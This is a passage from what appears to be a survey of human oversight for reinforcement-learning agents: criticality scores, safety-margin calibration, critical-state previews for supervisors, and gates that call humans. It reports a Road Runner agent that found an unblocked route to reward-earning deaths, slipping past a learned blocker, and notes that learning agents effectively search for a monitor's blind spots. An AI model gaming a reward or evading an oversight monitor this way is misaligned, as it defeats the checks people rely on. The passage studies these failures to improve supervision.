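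Still, curves that are right on average can be wrong at particular scores. Grushin and colleagues roughly estimate that a point near either end of the score range rests on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 moments, and that the real coverage there could be 8 to 10 percentage points below 95%. They consider this estimate unreliable and put more trust in the check on held-out data. But that check pools all scores, so it could miss errors at high scores, which are rare in ordinary play but would trigger a call for help. Because of the trimming, the tables contain no data for the very highest scores.

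### The last steps before destruction

A margin is useful for supervision only if it falls before something goes wrong. Grushin and colleagues looked at 100 episodes of Beamrider and recorded the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed. They could not do the same in Pong, where the agents lost too few points. The mean margins were as follows:

| Tolerance | Agent | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
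|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The margins fall before destruction, though very late for APE-X. Four steps before the end, its mean margin is indistinguishable from the average over the whole game, at either tolerance. The A3C agent's margin is already well below average at that point, and its decline may have started earlier, since the table goes back only four steps.

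The paper does not state how long a step lasts. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and researchers commonly let the agent choose an action once every four frames. At that rate, four steps take about a quarter of a second, which is too short for a person to notice an alarm, understand the situation and take over. An automatic fallback could react in time, if there is an action that can still save the ship within four steps.

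The 47% figure also comes from the final step. In 47% of cases, the A3C agent's fast score one step before destruction was among the top 5% of its scores over all steps. Grushin and colleagues conclude from this that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. High scores correspond to low margins by construction, so these cases can reasonably be described as losses within the lowest 5% of margins. For APE-X, however, the figure was only 22%.

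Picking 5% of steps at random would catch 5% of these moments, so the score does 9.4 times better than chance for A3C and 4.4 times better for APE-X. Those are considerable gains for such a crude score. But the experiment involved no human supervision, and we don't know whether an intervention would have saved the ship. In some of the 47% of cases, it may already have been too late to save the ship one step before the end.

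Supervising 5% of decisions would also mean checking many steps for each one that comes just before destruction. In an episode of 2,000 steps (an invented figure, though Beamrider episodes often run to thousands), the top 5% would be 100 steps. On average, 0.47 of them would be the step just before destruction, or about one flagged step in 213. Some of the other flagged steps may be near misses that also deserve attention, but the experiment did not count near misses.

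A looser rule would catch more destructions but raise more false alarms. At a tolerance of 0.5, the APE-X agent's margin was zero one step before destruction in all 100 episodes, so a gate that fired at zero would have caught every one. But it would also have fired often during the rest of play. If the agent's margins at this tolerance were only ever 0, 1 or 2, the reported mean and standard deviation imply that the margin was zero at nearly 40% of all steps.

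### When the policy itself is the problem

True criticality is surprisingly low, and can be negative, when the agent is about to destroy itself. In a made-up example, an agent is steering its ship into an enemy's shot. Its policy would earn one more point before the ship is destroyed, while random moves would sometimes dodge the shot and earn three points on average. True criticality is then 1 − 3 = −2.

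The Beamrider results partly support Grushin and colleagues' hope that the fast score stays high in such situations, so that supervisors still get a warning. Just before destruction, both agents' safety margins were far below average, so the fast score was higher than usual. But it was outside the top 5% in 53% of the A3C agent's destructions and 78% of the APE-X agent's, so a supervisor with an intervention budget of 5% would have missed those cases.

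The experiment also did not establish that these were cases of the paradox. Grushin and colleagues never measured true criticality near the end of an episode, because they excluded the last 32 steps when they sampled moments for calibration. The margins in the table above therefore come from curves fitted only to earlier moments. Some of the final steps may also have been unrecoverable, with true criticality low because no action could have saved the ship. A more direct test would rewind each game from the moment of destruction and let a stronger player take over at successively earlier steps. This would find the last step from which the ship could still escape, and the score at that step is the one that matters to a supervisor.

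A monitor can avoid the paradox by learning from the agent's accidents. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) ran trained agents many times and labelled each episode by whether it broke a safety requirement. They grouped two states together if each action's value fell into the same range in both. Using these groups, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the current episode would end in a violation.

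On three benchmark tasks, the monitor predicted violations about halfway through the episode, with few false alarms. The agent's own mistakes raise the predicted risk, whereas they lower true criticality as defined. The warning times of half an episode here and four steps in Beamrider are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The monitor also needs recorded violations to learn from, and it predicts that an episode will end badly without identifying the decision that would change the outcome.

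### Other ways to define criticality

Grushin and colleagues considered four other definitions of true criticality and rejected them all. One would measure the loss against the best possible policy instead of the agent's own. This would remove the paradox and make criticality depend only on the state. But it requires a policy close to the best possible one, which nobody has for most tasks. Anyone who had one would presumably deploy it instead of the agent.

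Another candidate is the variance of the return under random actions. Their objection is an example with 21 actions. In one state the policy's choice earns 100 and each of the others earns −100. Departing from the policy costs 200, and the variance is about 1,814. In a second state the actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the policy picks the best. A random action there costs only 100 on average, yet the variance is about 3,667, twice as high. (Under their own definition the first loss is 190 and not 200, because a random action sometimes matches the policy's choice, but the order stays the same.)

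The example is correct, but a small change to it favours variance. If the policy mistakenly picks one of the actions worth −100 in the first state, true criticality drops from about 190 to −9.5, while the variance is still 1,814. The variance therefore still indicates that a much better choice exists, which a supervisor of a faulty agent needs to know. The standard deviation that Shen and colleagues used for language-model agents has some of this advantage, as long as the agent does not make the same mistake every time.

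Grushin and colleagues reject the two remaining candidates. The first replaces the agent's action with the one its policy rates worst, but that action may in fact be harmless, whereas random actions don't depend on the policy's ratings. The second leaves out the discount, which would measure the agent against a goal it was not trained to pursue.

That last argument is weak for safety. At a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 300 steps from now counts for about 5% of an immediate one, even though it is just as bad for the person injured.

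Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, found a way to use worst-case actions without relying on the policy's opinion of them. They work with robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, and define criticality as the most harm that a small error in the robot's movement can do:

criticality = max over |δ| ≤ ε of F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

Here a is the demonstrated action, δ is the error, ε is the largest error allowed on each axis of movement, and F is a learned estimate that rises as failure becomes more likely. A second network is trained by reinforcement learning to find the worst δ, with more reward when the robot fails. Because it learns from real failures, it can discover weaknesses that the robot's own policy does not reflect.

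Limiting the size of the error also solves Spielberg and Azaria's problem of the car on an empty road, because a slight nudge of the wheel is harmless there. But the result depends on ε. Ciftci and colleagues set it to 0.2 for hammering a nail and 0.005 for three other tasks, with commands ranging from −1 to 1.

In one demonstration of the hammering task, their score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before the grasp. The gap between the best and average action values, and the variance of action values, both missed this phase and peaked later, during contact. A small error while lining up makes the hammer fall, even though this phase looks uneventful.

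To test the scores on a larger scale, Ciftci and colleagues trained robots with extra weight on high-scoring states. Over four simulated tasks, success averaged 61.5% with their score, 49.2% with variance, 46.0% with best minus average and 48.5% with equal weighting. On a peg-insertion task, however, their score did no better than equal weighting (25% against 26%). Better training results are only indirect evidence that a score finds the moments when a supervisor should watch, but they do suggest that a test built on random actions can miss the precise movements in which a competent robot is most likely to make a mistake.

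### The need for a simulator, and later evidence

Estimating true criticality requires a simulator that either can save and restore its state or always produces the same result from the same actions. Restoring a saved state lets all the disturbed runs start from the same moment. If the simulator can't save its state, one can reach that moment by replaying the episode from the beginning for each run.

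Atari games have both properties, but the estimates still contained some outside noise. The APE-X agent's action values varied slightly each time it saw the same screen, so the return from the single undisturbed run that Grushin and colleagues used as a baseline may differ from the agent's expected return.

Events on a road or in a hospital ward cannot be reset and run again, so a physical agent's safety margins have to come from a simulation. Grushin and colleagues leave to future work whether such margins remain accurate in the real world and whether they help the people who supervise agents. Shen and colleagues could measure criticality for agents that search the web because those agents only looked things up, so there was nothing to undo between trials.

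No independent group appears to have replicated the safety-margin experiments. The closest later test is *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026). It uses a simulator in which eight agents of three types (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire, and any moment can be replayed with different actions. Moghaddasi trained critics, networks that predict the team's return for each action an agent could take, and compared their predictions with what happened in the replays.

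Four critics predicted the team's return well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But the differences they predicted between one agent's actions were 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large when more replays were used to reduce noise in the comparison. Calibrating a score as Grushin and colleagues propose would correct an exaggeration by a constant factor.

More troublingly, in 19 to 47 of the 64 cases examined for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still rated some above others. A criticality score computed from those ratings would mark these cases as needing attention even though the choice of action made no difference. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for a hand crew, a bulldozer and an aircraft, as they had before any training. These critics were built specifically to divide credit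 among teammates, and seven of the eight moments examined came late in the fire, when there may have been little left to decide. Even so, the results are a reason not to trust differences between action values merely because the values themselves are accurate.

Moghaddasi's experiment also shows that randomness in the environment makes measurement hard. For one critic, even 256 replays of each action left too much noise to rank an agent's actions reliably. Using the same random events in the runs being compared greatly reduces this noise, because differences then come from the actions rather than luck. In a test of the one-step effect of an agent's firefighting, giving each run its own random events made the variance of the estimate 934 times larger.

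## Showing people an agent's critical states before deployment

A score too rough to trigger alarms may still be useful before deployment, when a person has time to look at the states it picks out. Its mistakes can also reveal what the agent has failed to learn. For example, a driving agent that assigns nearly the same value to stopping at a red light and driving through it has missed something basic. Huang and colleagues therefore propose showing a future supervisor what the agent does in the states it treats as critical. The supervisor can then refuse to deploy the agent, or learn where she will need to take control.

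People usually get only a summary statistic, for example that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident. A passenger can't learn from this which situations the car still cannot handle. She might find out by riding in it long enough, but if she finds out in a critical state, it may be too late to recover.

### Three cases at run time

The supervisor compares the agent's critical states with the ones she considers critical. She may find that the agent takes the wrong action in a critical state, omits a critical state, or includes a routine one. Huang and colleagues imagine a car that treats three situations as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One person refuses to ride in it because they see no reason to stop at an empty crosswalk. Another accepts the car but notices that its critical states don't include a pedestrian crossing away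 from a crosswalk, and is ready to take over if that happens.

Once the agent is running, every state falls into one of three cases:

| The state is critical to | What the supervisor should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not the supervisor (whatever the agent's score) | Leave the agent in control | She does not mind which action it takes |
| Both the supervisor and the agent | Leave the agent in control | She has seen and approved what it does in such states |
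| The supervisor only | Take control at once | The agent has not learned that the choice matters |

Without a preview of the agent's critical states, a human overseer could not tell which of the states that worry her are ones the agent can handle, and she would be tempted to take over in all of them.

The scheme relies on the supervisor's own idea of what is critical, which can be wrong. She might leave a robot alone during a phase that looks uneventful but is critical, such as when it lines up the gripper in Ciftci and colleagues' hammering task. She also has to assume that a car that brakes for one pedestrian will brake for others in similar situations. And an agent may choose correctly in a state that it does not score as critical, so she may take over unnecessarily.

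### What people noticed in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to different errors in a set of critical states. They made the sets for Pong by hand, each with at most one error. They recruited 72 participants online and divided them among six conditions. One group saw a correct set. Four others saw a set with a missing critical state, a wrong action, an obvious false positive or a milder false positive. The sixth saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Every participant then said whether they would take control in each of six situations. Participants generally agreed that two of these situations were critical.

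People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent less, were less willing to deploy it and were more inclined to think it needed help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). Neither a missing critical state nor a false positive significantly worsened any of these ratings. People who had seen either of these two errors took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

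Even after seeing a correct set, almost half the participants chose to take control in a critical situation. Under the three-case rule, none of them should have, because they had watched the agent act correctly in similar states. They still tended to intervene less than people who had seen only the statistic.

### Telling two driving policies apart

The second study used trained policies, so a program had to pick the states. It recorded 10,000 steps of each policy's driving and kept the 10% with the highest criticality scores. It then grouped those 1,000 states into ten clusters by how the policy's network represented them, and took the most critical state from each. Clustering helps prevent the ten chosen states from all showing the same scene.

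Both policies steered a car past slower traffic on a highway. Policy A, the better one, crashed once every 700 steps on average. Policy B, which had less than a third of A's training, crashed once every 640 steps. B crashed only about 9% more often, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle. B's critical states included two false positives.

Sixty participants, in three groups, previewed both policies through critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute recording of the car driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of situations, seven of them critical. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). This group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy, which helps only in situations the agent can handle. They also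 reported more trust in A, but the evidence that the type of preview affected trust was weak (p = 0.1).

Those two p-values differ partly because each participant gave one trust rating per policy but seven takeover ratings, for 840 takeover ratings in all. The reported test appears to account for each person's general readiness to intervene, but otherwise to treat their seven ratings of a policy as independent. Someone who disliked B would give it seven high ratings, so the true p-value is probably larger than 0.001.

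The test also pools the seven situations, so it shows that people were warier of B overall, but not whether they knew where to intervene, which a supervisor needs to know. Nobody in the study had to take over from a moving car. The study used only two policies, so the result may depend on B's particular mistakes.

### Video summaries of an agent

Amir and Amir (2018) developed a similar method, *HIGHLIGHTS*, which uses short videos because they reasoned that a single moment means little without what comes before and after it. Their program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and finds the moments with the largest gap between the best and worst action values. It then makes a summary of five clips, each 40 steps long. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each candidate with the most similar clip already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so the summary can include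 different kinds of scene.

The study used three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The best agent took more risks early on, which some viewers of the opening clips mistook for bad play.

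In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of making the right choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic method as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the variant. If people shown random clips chose correctly 60% of the time (an invented figure), these ratios would mean about 82% with the basic method and 89% with the variant.

People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary may think it is sufficient because they do not know what it left out.

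Picking the better of two agents is easier than knowing when to take control from one of them, but people can still pick wrongly. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that the same moments, such as escaping from danger, may be important for both a strong and a weak agent. If both act well in those moments, their summaries will look alike, however much the agents differ elsewhere. A poorly trained agent's summary may also show the wrong clips, because they are chosen using its inaccurate action values.

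### Later user studies

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tested summaries on a task closer to a supervisor's job. Their agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway, but in the leftmost lane it did nothing but accelerate or nothing but slow down. To choose the clips, they trained a model on each candidate summary and measured how well it predicted the agent's actions in other recordings:

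score = average of log P(a|s)

where P(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to the action a that the agent took in state s. After watching five episodes, the participants saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Among 160 people, those who had seen a high-scoring summary did better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

This is encouraging, but the experiment did not include HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, so we don't know whether the new method is better than either. The score also averages over all recorded states, so common ones dominate, although Menkes and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour on an empty road, however common, hardly matters for takeovers. In their pilot study, when a summary contained a collision, people tended to associate the agent with collisions and overlook its speed and lane changes.

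*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaced the clips with a text summary of the agent's habits, which a language model wrote from descriptions of 50 episodes. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. On one of the three questions, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

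Text has one advantage over film because it can describe a weakness directly. For example, the summary of an agent that dodged moving obstacles described its trouble with closely spaced ones. But a language model can also make things up. It wrote that another agent frequently checked for walls, and none of the three experts who reviewed that summary agreed.

People may also find unsafe agents harder to judge than safe ones. In *xSRL* (2024), participants given only an explanation of an agent's overall behaviour answered about 74% of questions correctly for safe agents and 60% for unsafe ones.

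### Noticing what is missing

The main weakness of a critical-state preview is that the supervisor has to notice which states are missing from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a heavy burden on her, because she needs to know the task well and work out from ten examples which other states the agent treats as critical. The Pong study suggests that people are much better at spotting a wrong action they are shown than at noticing that a state is missing.

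Even if she notices that a state is missing, she cannot be sure why. The agent may not treat it as critical, which is the error she is looking for. But the program may also have put it in a cluster with a more critical state and shown only that one, or the state may never have come up in the recording. A situation that arises on average once in 20,000 steps has about a 61% chance of being absent from a recording of 10,000 steps, so rare dangers are easy to miss whatever the agent has learned about them.

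*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) showed how misleading such gaps can be. The agent in the study learned to reach a goal in a simple four-room world, always starting from the same room, and usually failed when it started from another. Participants watched ten recordings from the familiar room, then chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do in the unfamiliar one. Those who had seen critical states were right 14.6% of the time, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assume an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

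They also guided the agent to many different reachable places and showed people what it did from there. Accuracy rose to 36.4%, significantly better than with critical states but hardly better than guessing. These figures are rough because each group had only ten people. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the type of preview made no significant difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest studying how people generalise from the examples and then adding states that correct their misunderstandings. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) explored part of this idea by basing summaries on two models of how a viewer predicts an agent's actions. In one, the viewer expects the agent to act as it did in similar states, and in the other, the viewer infers the agent's goals and predicts its actions from them. Participants then had to predict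 what the agent would do in states left out of the summary, as a supervisor would need to do.

A simpler remedy would be to have the supervisor list the situations that worry her. The developers would then put the agent in each one in a simulator and show her its action and criticality score. She would no longer have to infer anything from a situation's absence from the states she is shown, although she could still forget to list a situation.

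An overseer who previews an agent's critical states before deployment also has to remember them when she needs them, perhaps months later. A live display avoids this problem. Three developers tried a safety questionnaire from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), which includes a question about whether they highlight critical states for the human overseer. The two who worked on drones said yes, but they described in-flight screens showing proposed paths and warnings. The third, who worked on ground vehicles, said that nobody outside the training team would oversee the vehicles.

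### Good performance with odd critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about an agent that performs very well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that nobody should trust it, because it probably has not understood the task and will fail in unfamiliar situations.

One reason for doubt is that an agent can choose well even when its scores are inaccurate. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action only needs to rank the best action first. The size of the gap between the actions' scores determines how critical a state looks, but does not affect what such an agent does. For example, Grushin and colleagues' A3C agent played Pong almost perfectly despite its inaccurate scores.

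The size of the gap does matter for agents like Huang and colleagues', which are rewarded in training for acting randomly when the choice of action seems unimportant. If such an agent underestimates the stakes in a state and still acts randomly after deployment, it will sometimes take a seriously harmful action. Failing to identify a critical state is therefore dangerous in itself. A false positive is less worrying, because the agent just sticks to one action where several would do.

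Frost and colleagues' agent shows that good performance in training does not guarantee good performance elsewhere, but their participants did not foresee its failures from its critical states. To test whether odd critical states predict failure, researchers could train many agents to the same level, ask people how sensible each one's critical states look, and check whether the agents with odd ones fail more often in new situations. In the meantime, an odd critical state is a good reason to test the agent further in similar situations, but not enough to reject it outright.

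## When to call a human during training and operation

A supervisor who has previewed an agent's critical states still has to recognise them once the agent is running. The alternative is a *gate*, a rule that decides at every step whether to call her. Most gates follow the same routine:

1. Compute a score for the current state, and often for the action the agent is about to take.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
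3. If the score is above the threshold, call the person.
4. The person replaces the agent's action or takes control for a while.
5. Return control to the agent once the state meets a second condition.

The second condition is usually stricter than the first. If both decisions used the same threshold, control would pass back and forth every few steps whenever the score hovered around it. Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

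In a human-gated system, a person does the first two steps in her head. She can notice dangers that no score measures, but she has to watch all the time. An agent-gated system calls her only when its score is high, so she can do something else in between, but nobody is watching when the gate misses a critical state.

### Watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this, because an agent learns that an action is disastrous by trying it. So they had a human block catastrophic actions, then trained a program to take over.

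The experiments used three Atari games, each with one outcome defined as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the player. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been a poor choice, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

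Two of the paper's authors served as the human overseers. They slowed the game down and watched every frame for about four and a half hours. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, they blocked its action, a safe one replaced it, and the agent received a penalty.

The human overseers' decisions then served as training data for a *blocker*, a classifier that stops the actions a human would have stopped. It takes the screen and the proposed action as input and blocks the action if the classifier's output exceeds a threshold. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions but lets few catastrophes through, so the method is to start low and raise the threshold only until the agent can learn the game. The blocker took over from the humans for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

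The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it was not designed for, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames. An earlier version of the blocker had failed badly. Agents can earn extra points in this game by dying at the right moment, because they then replay part of the easy first level. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The position looked unlike the others in the game, which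 is presumably why the blocker didn't stop the agent.

Blockers that oversee a learning agent generally have this weakness. If a harmful action earns reward, the agent's trial and error amounts to a search for cases that the blocker misclassifies. A blocker that performs well on recorded data may therefore do worse once the agent has adapted to it.

The blocker also had to stay in place after the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues compared it with a large penalty for catastrophes and no blocking, and the agents that received only the penalty never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty, and further training gradually eroded what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped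 completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action.

### The cost in human hours

The time a person has to spend on training a blocker follows from a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time it takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the product t × ρ × N is a little over four hours.

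Oversight took little time because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every two minutes of the overseer's time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely, the overseer would have watched for about 22 hours between attempts, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

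Harder games also increase the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch them all without a break.

One suggested remedy is to call the person only when the agent comes near a dangerous or unfamiliar region, on the strict condition that this rule never misses such a state. For any new kind of catastrophe, the rule must either block the action or make sure a person is watching.

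Testing can't fully establish this. If a gate catches all of 120 test catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence), and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 catastrophes caught without a miss. A test set also can't contain the kinds of catastrophe nobody has thought of. Criticality scores are much further from the standard, as Grushin and colleagues' Beamrider results showed.

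The condition makes sense if a single catastrophe is unacceptable. If some failures are tolerable, a gate that misses a few may still be worth having. Most later work on agent-run gates evaluates them by how well the agent performs for a given amount of human effort.

### Calling when a state is novel or risky

Hoque and colleagues' ThriftyDAgger is a method for robots that learn by imitating a person. It calls that person if either of two scores is too high.

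The novelty score comes from several copies of the robot's policy, each trained on a different random sample of the human demonstrations. The copies output similar actions in situations the demonstrations cover well but tend to diverge elsewhere, so the variance among their actions indicates how unfamiliar a state is.

The other score estimates the risk of failing at the task:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

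Here Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a and then follows its own policy, discounted the longer it takes. Unlike a criticality score, this risk does not depend on whether another action would do better, so it can be high even in a state from which the robot cannot recover.

The robot gets control back when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and its estimated risk is below the median for states it has visited. This risk threshold is much lower than the one that triggers a call, so interventions are long but infrequent.

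Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A real person helped through a keyboard. They compared it with a human gate, HG-DAgger, and with two gates, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, that call when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's:

| Gate | Calls per training episode | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
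|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger's robot had more than twice as many human actions to learn from as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. But the version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score received almost as much help and succeeded far less often, so the timing of the help mattered too. The robot's 20 successes out of 20 with human help are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

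Whether ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less than SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger depends on how long it takes to switch between robot and human control. By Hoque and colleagues' formula, ThriftyDAgger's few long interventions are less of a burden than SafeDAgger's many short ones if a switch takes more than about 8 time steps. For ThriftyDAgger to be less of a burden than LazyDAgger, a switch would have to take more than about 52 steps, in a task where an episode lasts at most 175.

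In a test on a real surgical robot, the task was to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts when trained with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 when trained with HG-DAgger. With human help, it succeeded every time under both methods.

### From a budget to a threshold

A person's time usually determines where the threshold goes. Suppose that a robot takes 10,000 steps a day and its supervisor can deal with 50 calls. The intervention budget is then 0.5% of steps. The designer takes the scores from a typical day, sorts them and sets the threshold so that exactly 50 are above it. If the 50th highest score is 7.3 and the 51st is 7.2, the threshold is 7.2. ThriftyDAgger does the same with all the states the robot has visited so far:

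threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of past scores

where α is the budget. This saves the designer from having to guess a number for each task, but the threshold reflects how much time the supervisor has and not how dangerous the task is. If 80 steps a day really need a person, even a perfect score will miss 30 of them. If only 10 do, at least 40 of the calls are unnecessary.

The calculation also holds only if tomorrow resembles the recording. If something unusual happens everywhere at once, as in the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of steps may exceed 7.2 that day. Calls to the supervisor then queue up, and raising the threshold to shorten the queue means ignoring states that would normally trigger a call.

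A gate with two scores can also exceed its budget for switching to a human. Hoque and colleagues applied a 1% budget to each score separately. Novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, which they describe as approximately within budget. Together the two come to 1.94%, nearly twice what a supervisor might have planned for. Giving each score half the budget would prevent most of this excess.

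Finally, a budget for calls does not limit how long the person stays in control. In training, the person carried out 42% of actions in successful episodes, despite the call budget of 1%, because each call led to a long intervention. With the fully trained robot, the share was still 20%. To limit the person's total workload, a designer has to count the steps under human control as well as the calls.

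### Gates that learn from the person

ThriftyDAgger's novelty score can keep triggering calls in states the robot already handles well, and can stay low in familiar states where the robot still makes mistakes. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, therefore train the gate to predict when an expert would disagree with the agent.

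AIM begins with two episodes in which the expert watches and steps in as needed. For each state where the expert acted, a network learns to give the expert's action a score of −1 and the agent's own action a score of +1 if the two differ by more than a set amount. The training also passes part of a high score back to the steps that led up to it, so that AIM can call the expert before the agent makes a mistake. The agent completed 82% of test drives in a simulator with this step and 57% without it.

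AIM calls the expert when the score is above the 95th percentile for states the agent has visited, and returns control when the agent's and expert's actions are close again. Cai and colleagues expect calls to become rarer as the agent improves and its scores fall. But because the threshold is a percentile, it would fall too if all the scores fell together, and AIM would call as often as before. Calls become rarer only if the agent's new states score lower than its old ones. In the experiments, the share of steps under expert control did decline.

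The "expert" was a trained driving policy, not a person. With 2,000 steps of expert time, ThriftyDAgger's agent completed 58% of test drives and HG-DAgger's completed 61%. The comparison counts every step of watching as expert time, so HG-DAgger's agent drove only 2,000 steps in all, while AIM's drove 7,700. This is a reasonable way to account for a person's attention, but it gives a step of passive watching the same weight as a step of driving.

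Cai and colleagues also tested whether the agent learned what to do in safety-critical states, which they defined as states where the expert steers, brakes or accelerates strongly. They measured how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in these states. This rate fell faster with AIM than with ThriftyDAgger, and after 5,000 steps it was about the same as when the expert decided when to intervene. In a simple test on a straight road, AIM called for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger called for help throughout the stretch with obstacles.

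The definition is convenient but rough. It includes hard acceleration on an empty road but leaves out a narrow gap that a car must pass through slowly, with small corrections. The measure also shows only indirectly whether help arrived when needed, because an agent may have learned the right action from help received elsewhere. A direct test would count the safety-critical states in which the agent was about to err and the gate did not call a human.

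Unlike simulated experts, people get tired and press the wrong key. Xue, An and Yan designed a gate to account for this in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. After each call, the person states whether it was justified and whether the latest intervention went better than the one before. The gate learns from these judgements, since people may find it easier to judge a call afterwards than to decide in real time when to step in. The driving agent receives only a penalty for the step that led to the call and doesn't copy what the person did.

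Xue and colleagues tested the method with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator, and added random delays to imitate remote control. The students were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, and the resulting agents completed 40% of test drives. With two methods in which the human decides when to take over, the students had to watch all 20,000 steps, and the agents completed only 17% and 19% of test drives. Agents trained with three other methods in which the agent decides when to ask for help completed between 0% and 6%.

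The gain in safety during training was smaller. The method had a safety cost of 51 (from collisions and leaving the road), while the other gates ranged from 55 to 74. Another limitation is that the person judges only the calls the gate makes. If the gate fails to call in a dangerous state, nobody is watching, so nobody can report the miss. To find missed states, a developer would also need people to review a random sample of the uninterrupted driving.

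### Calling when the agent is stuck

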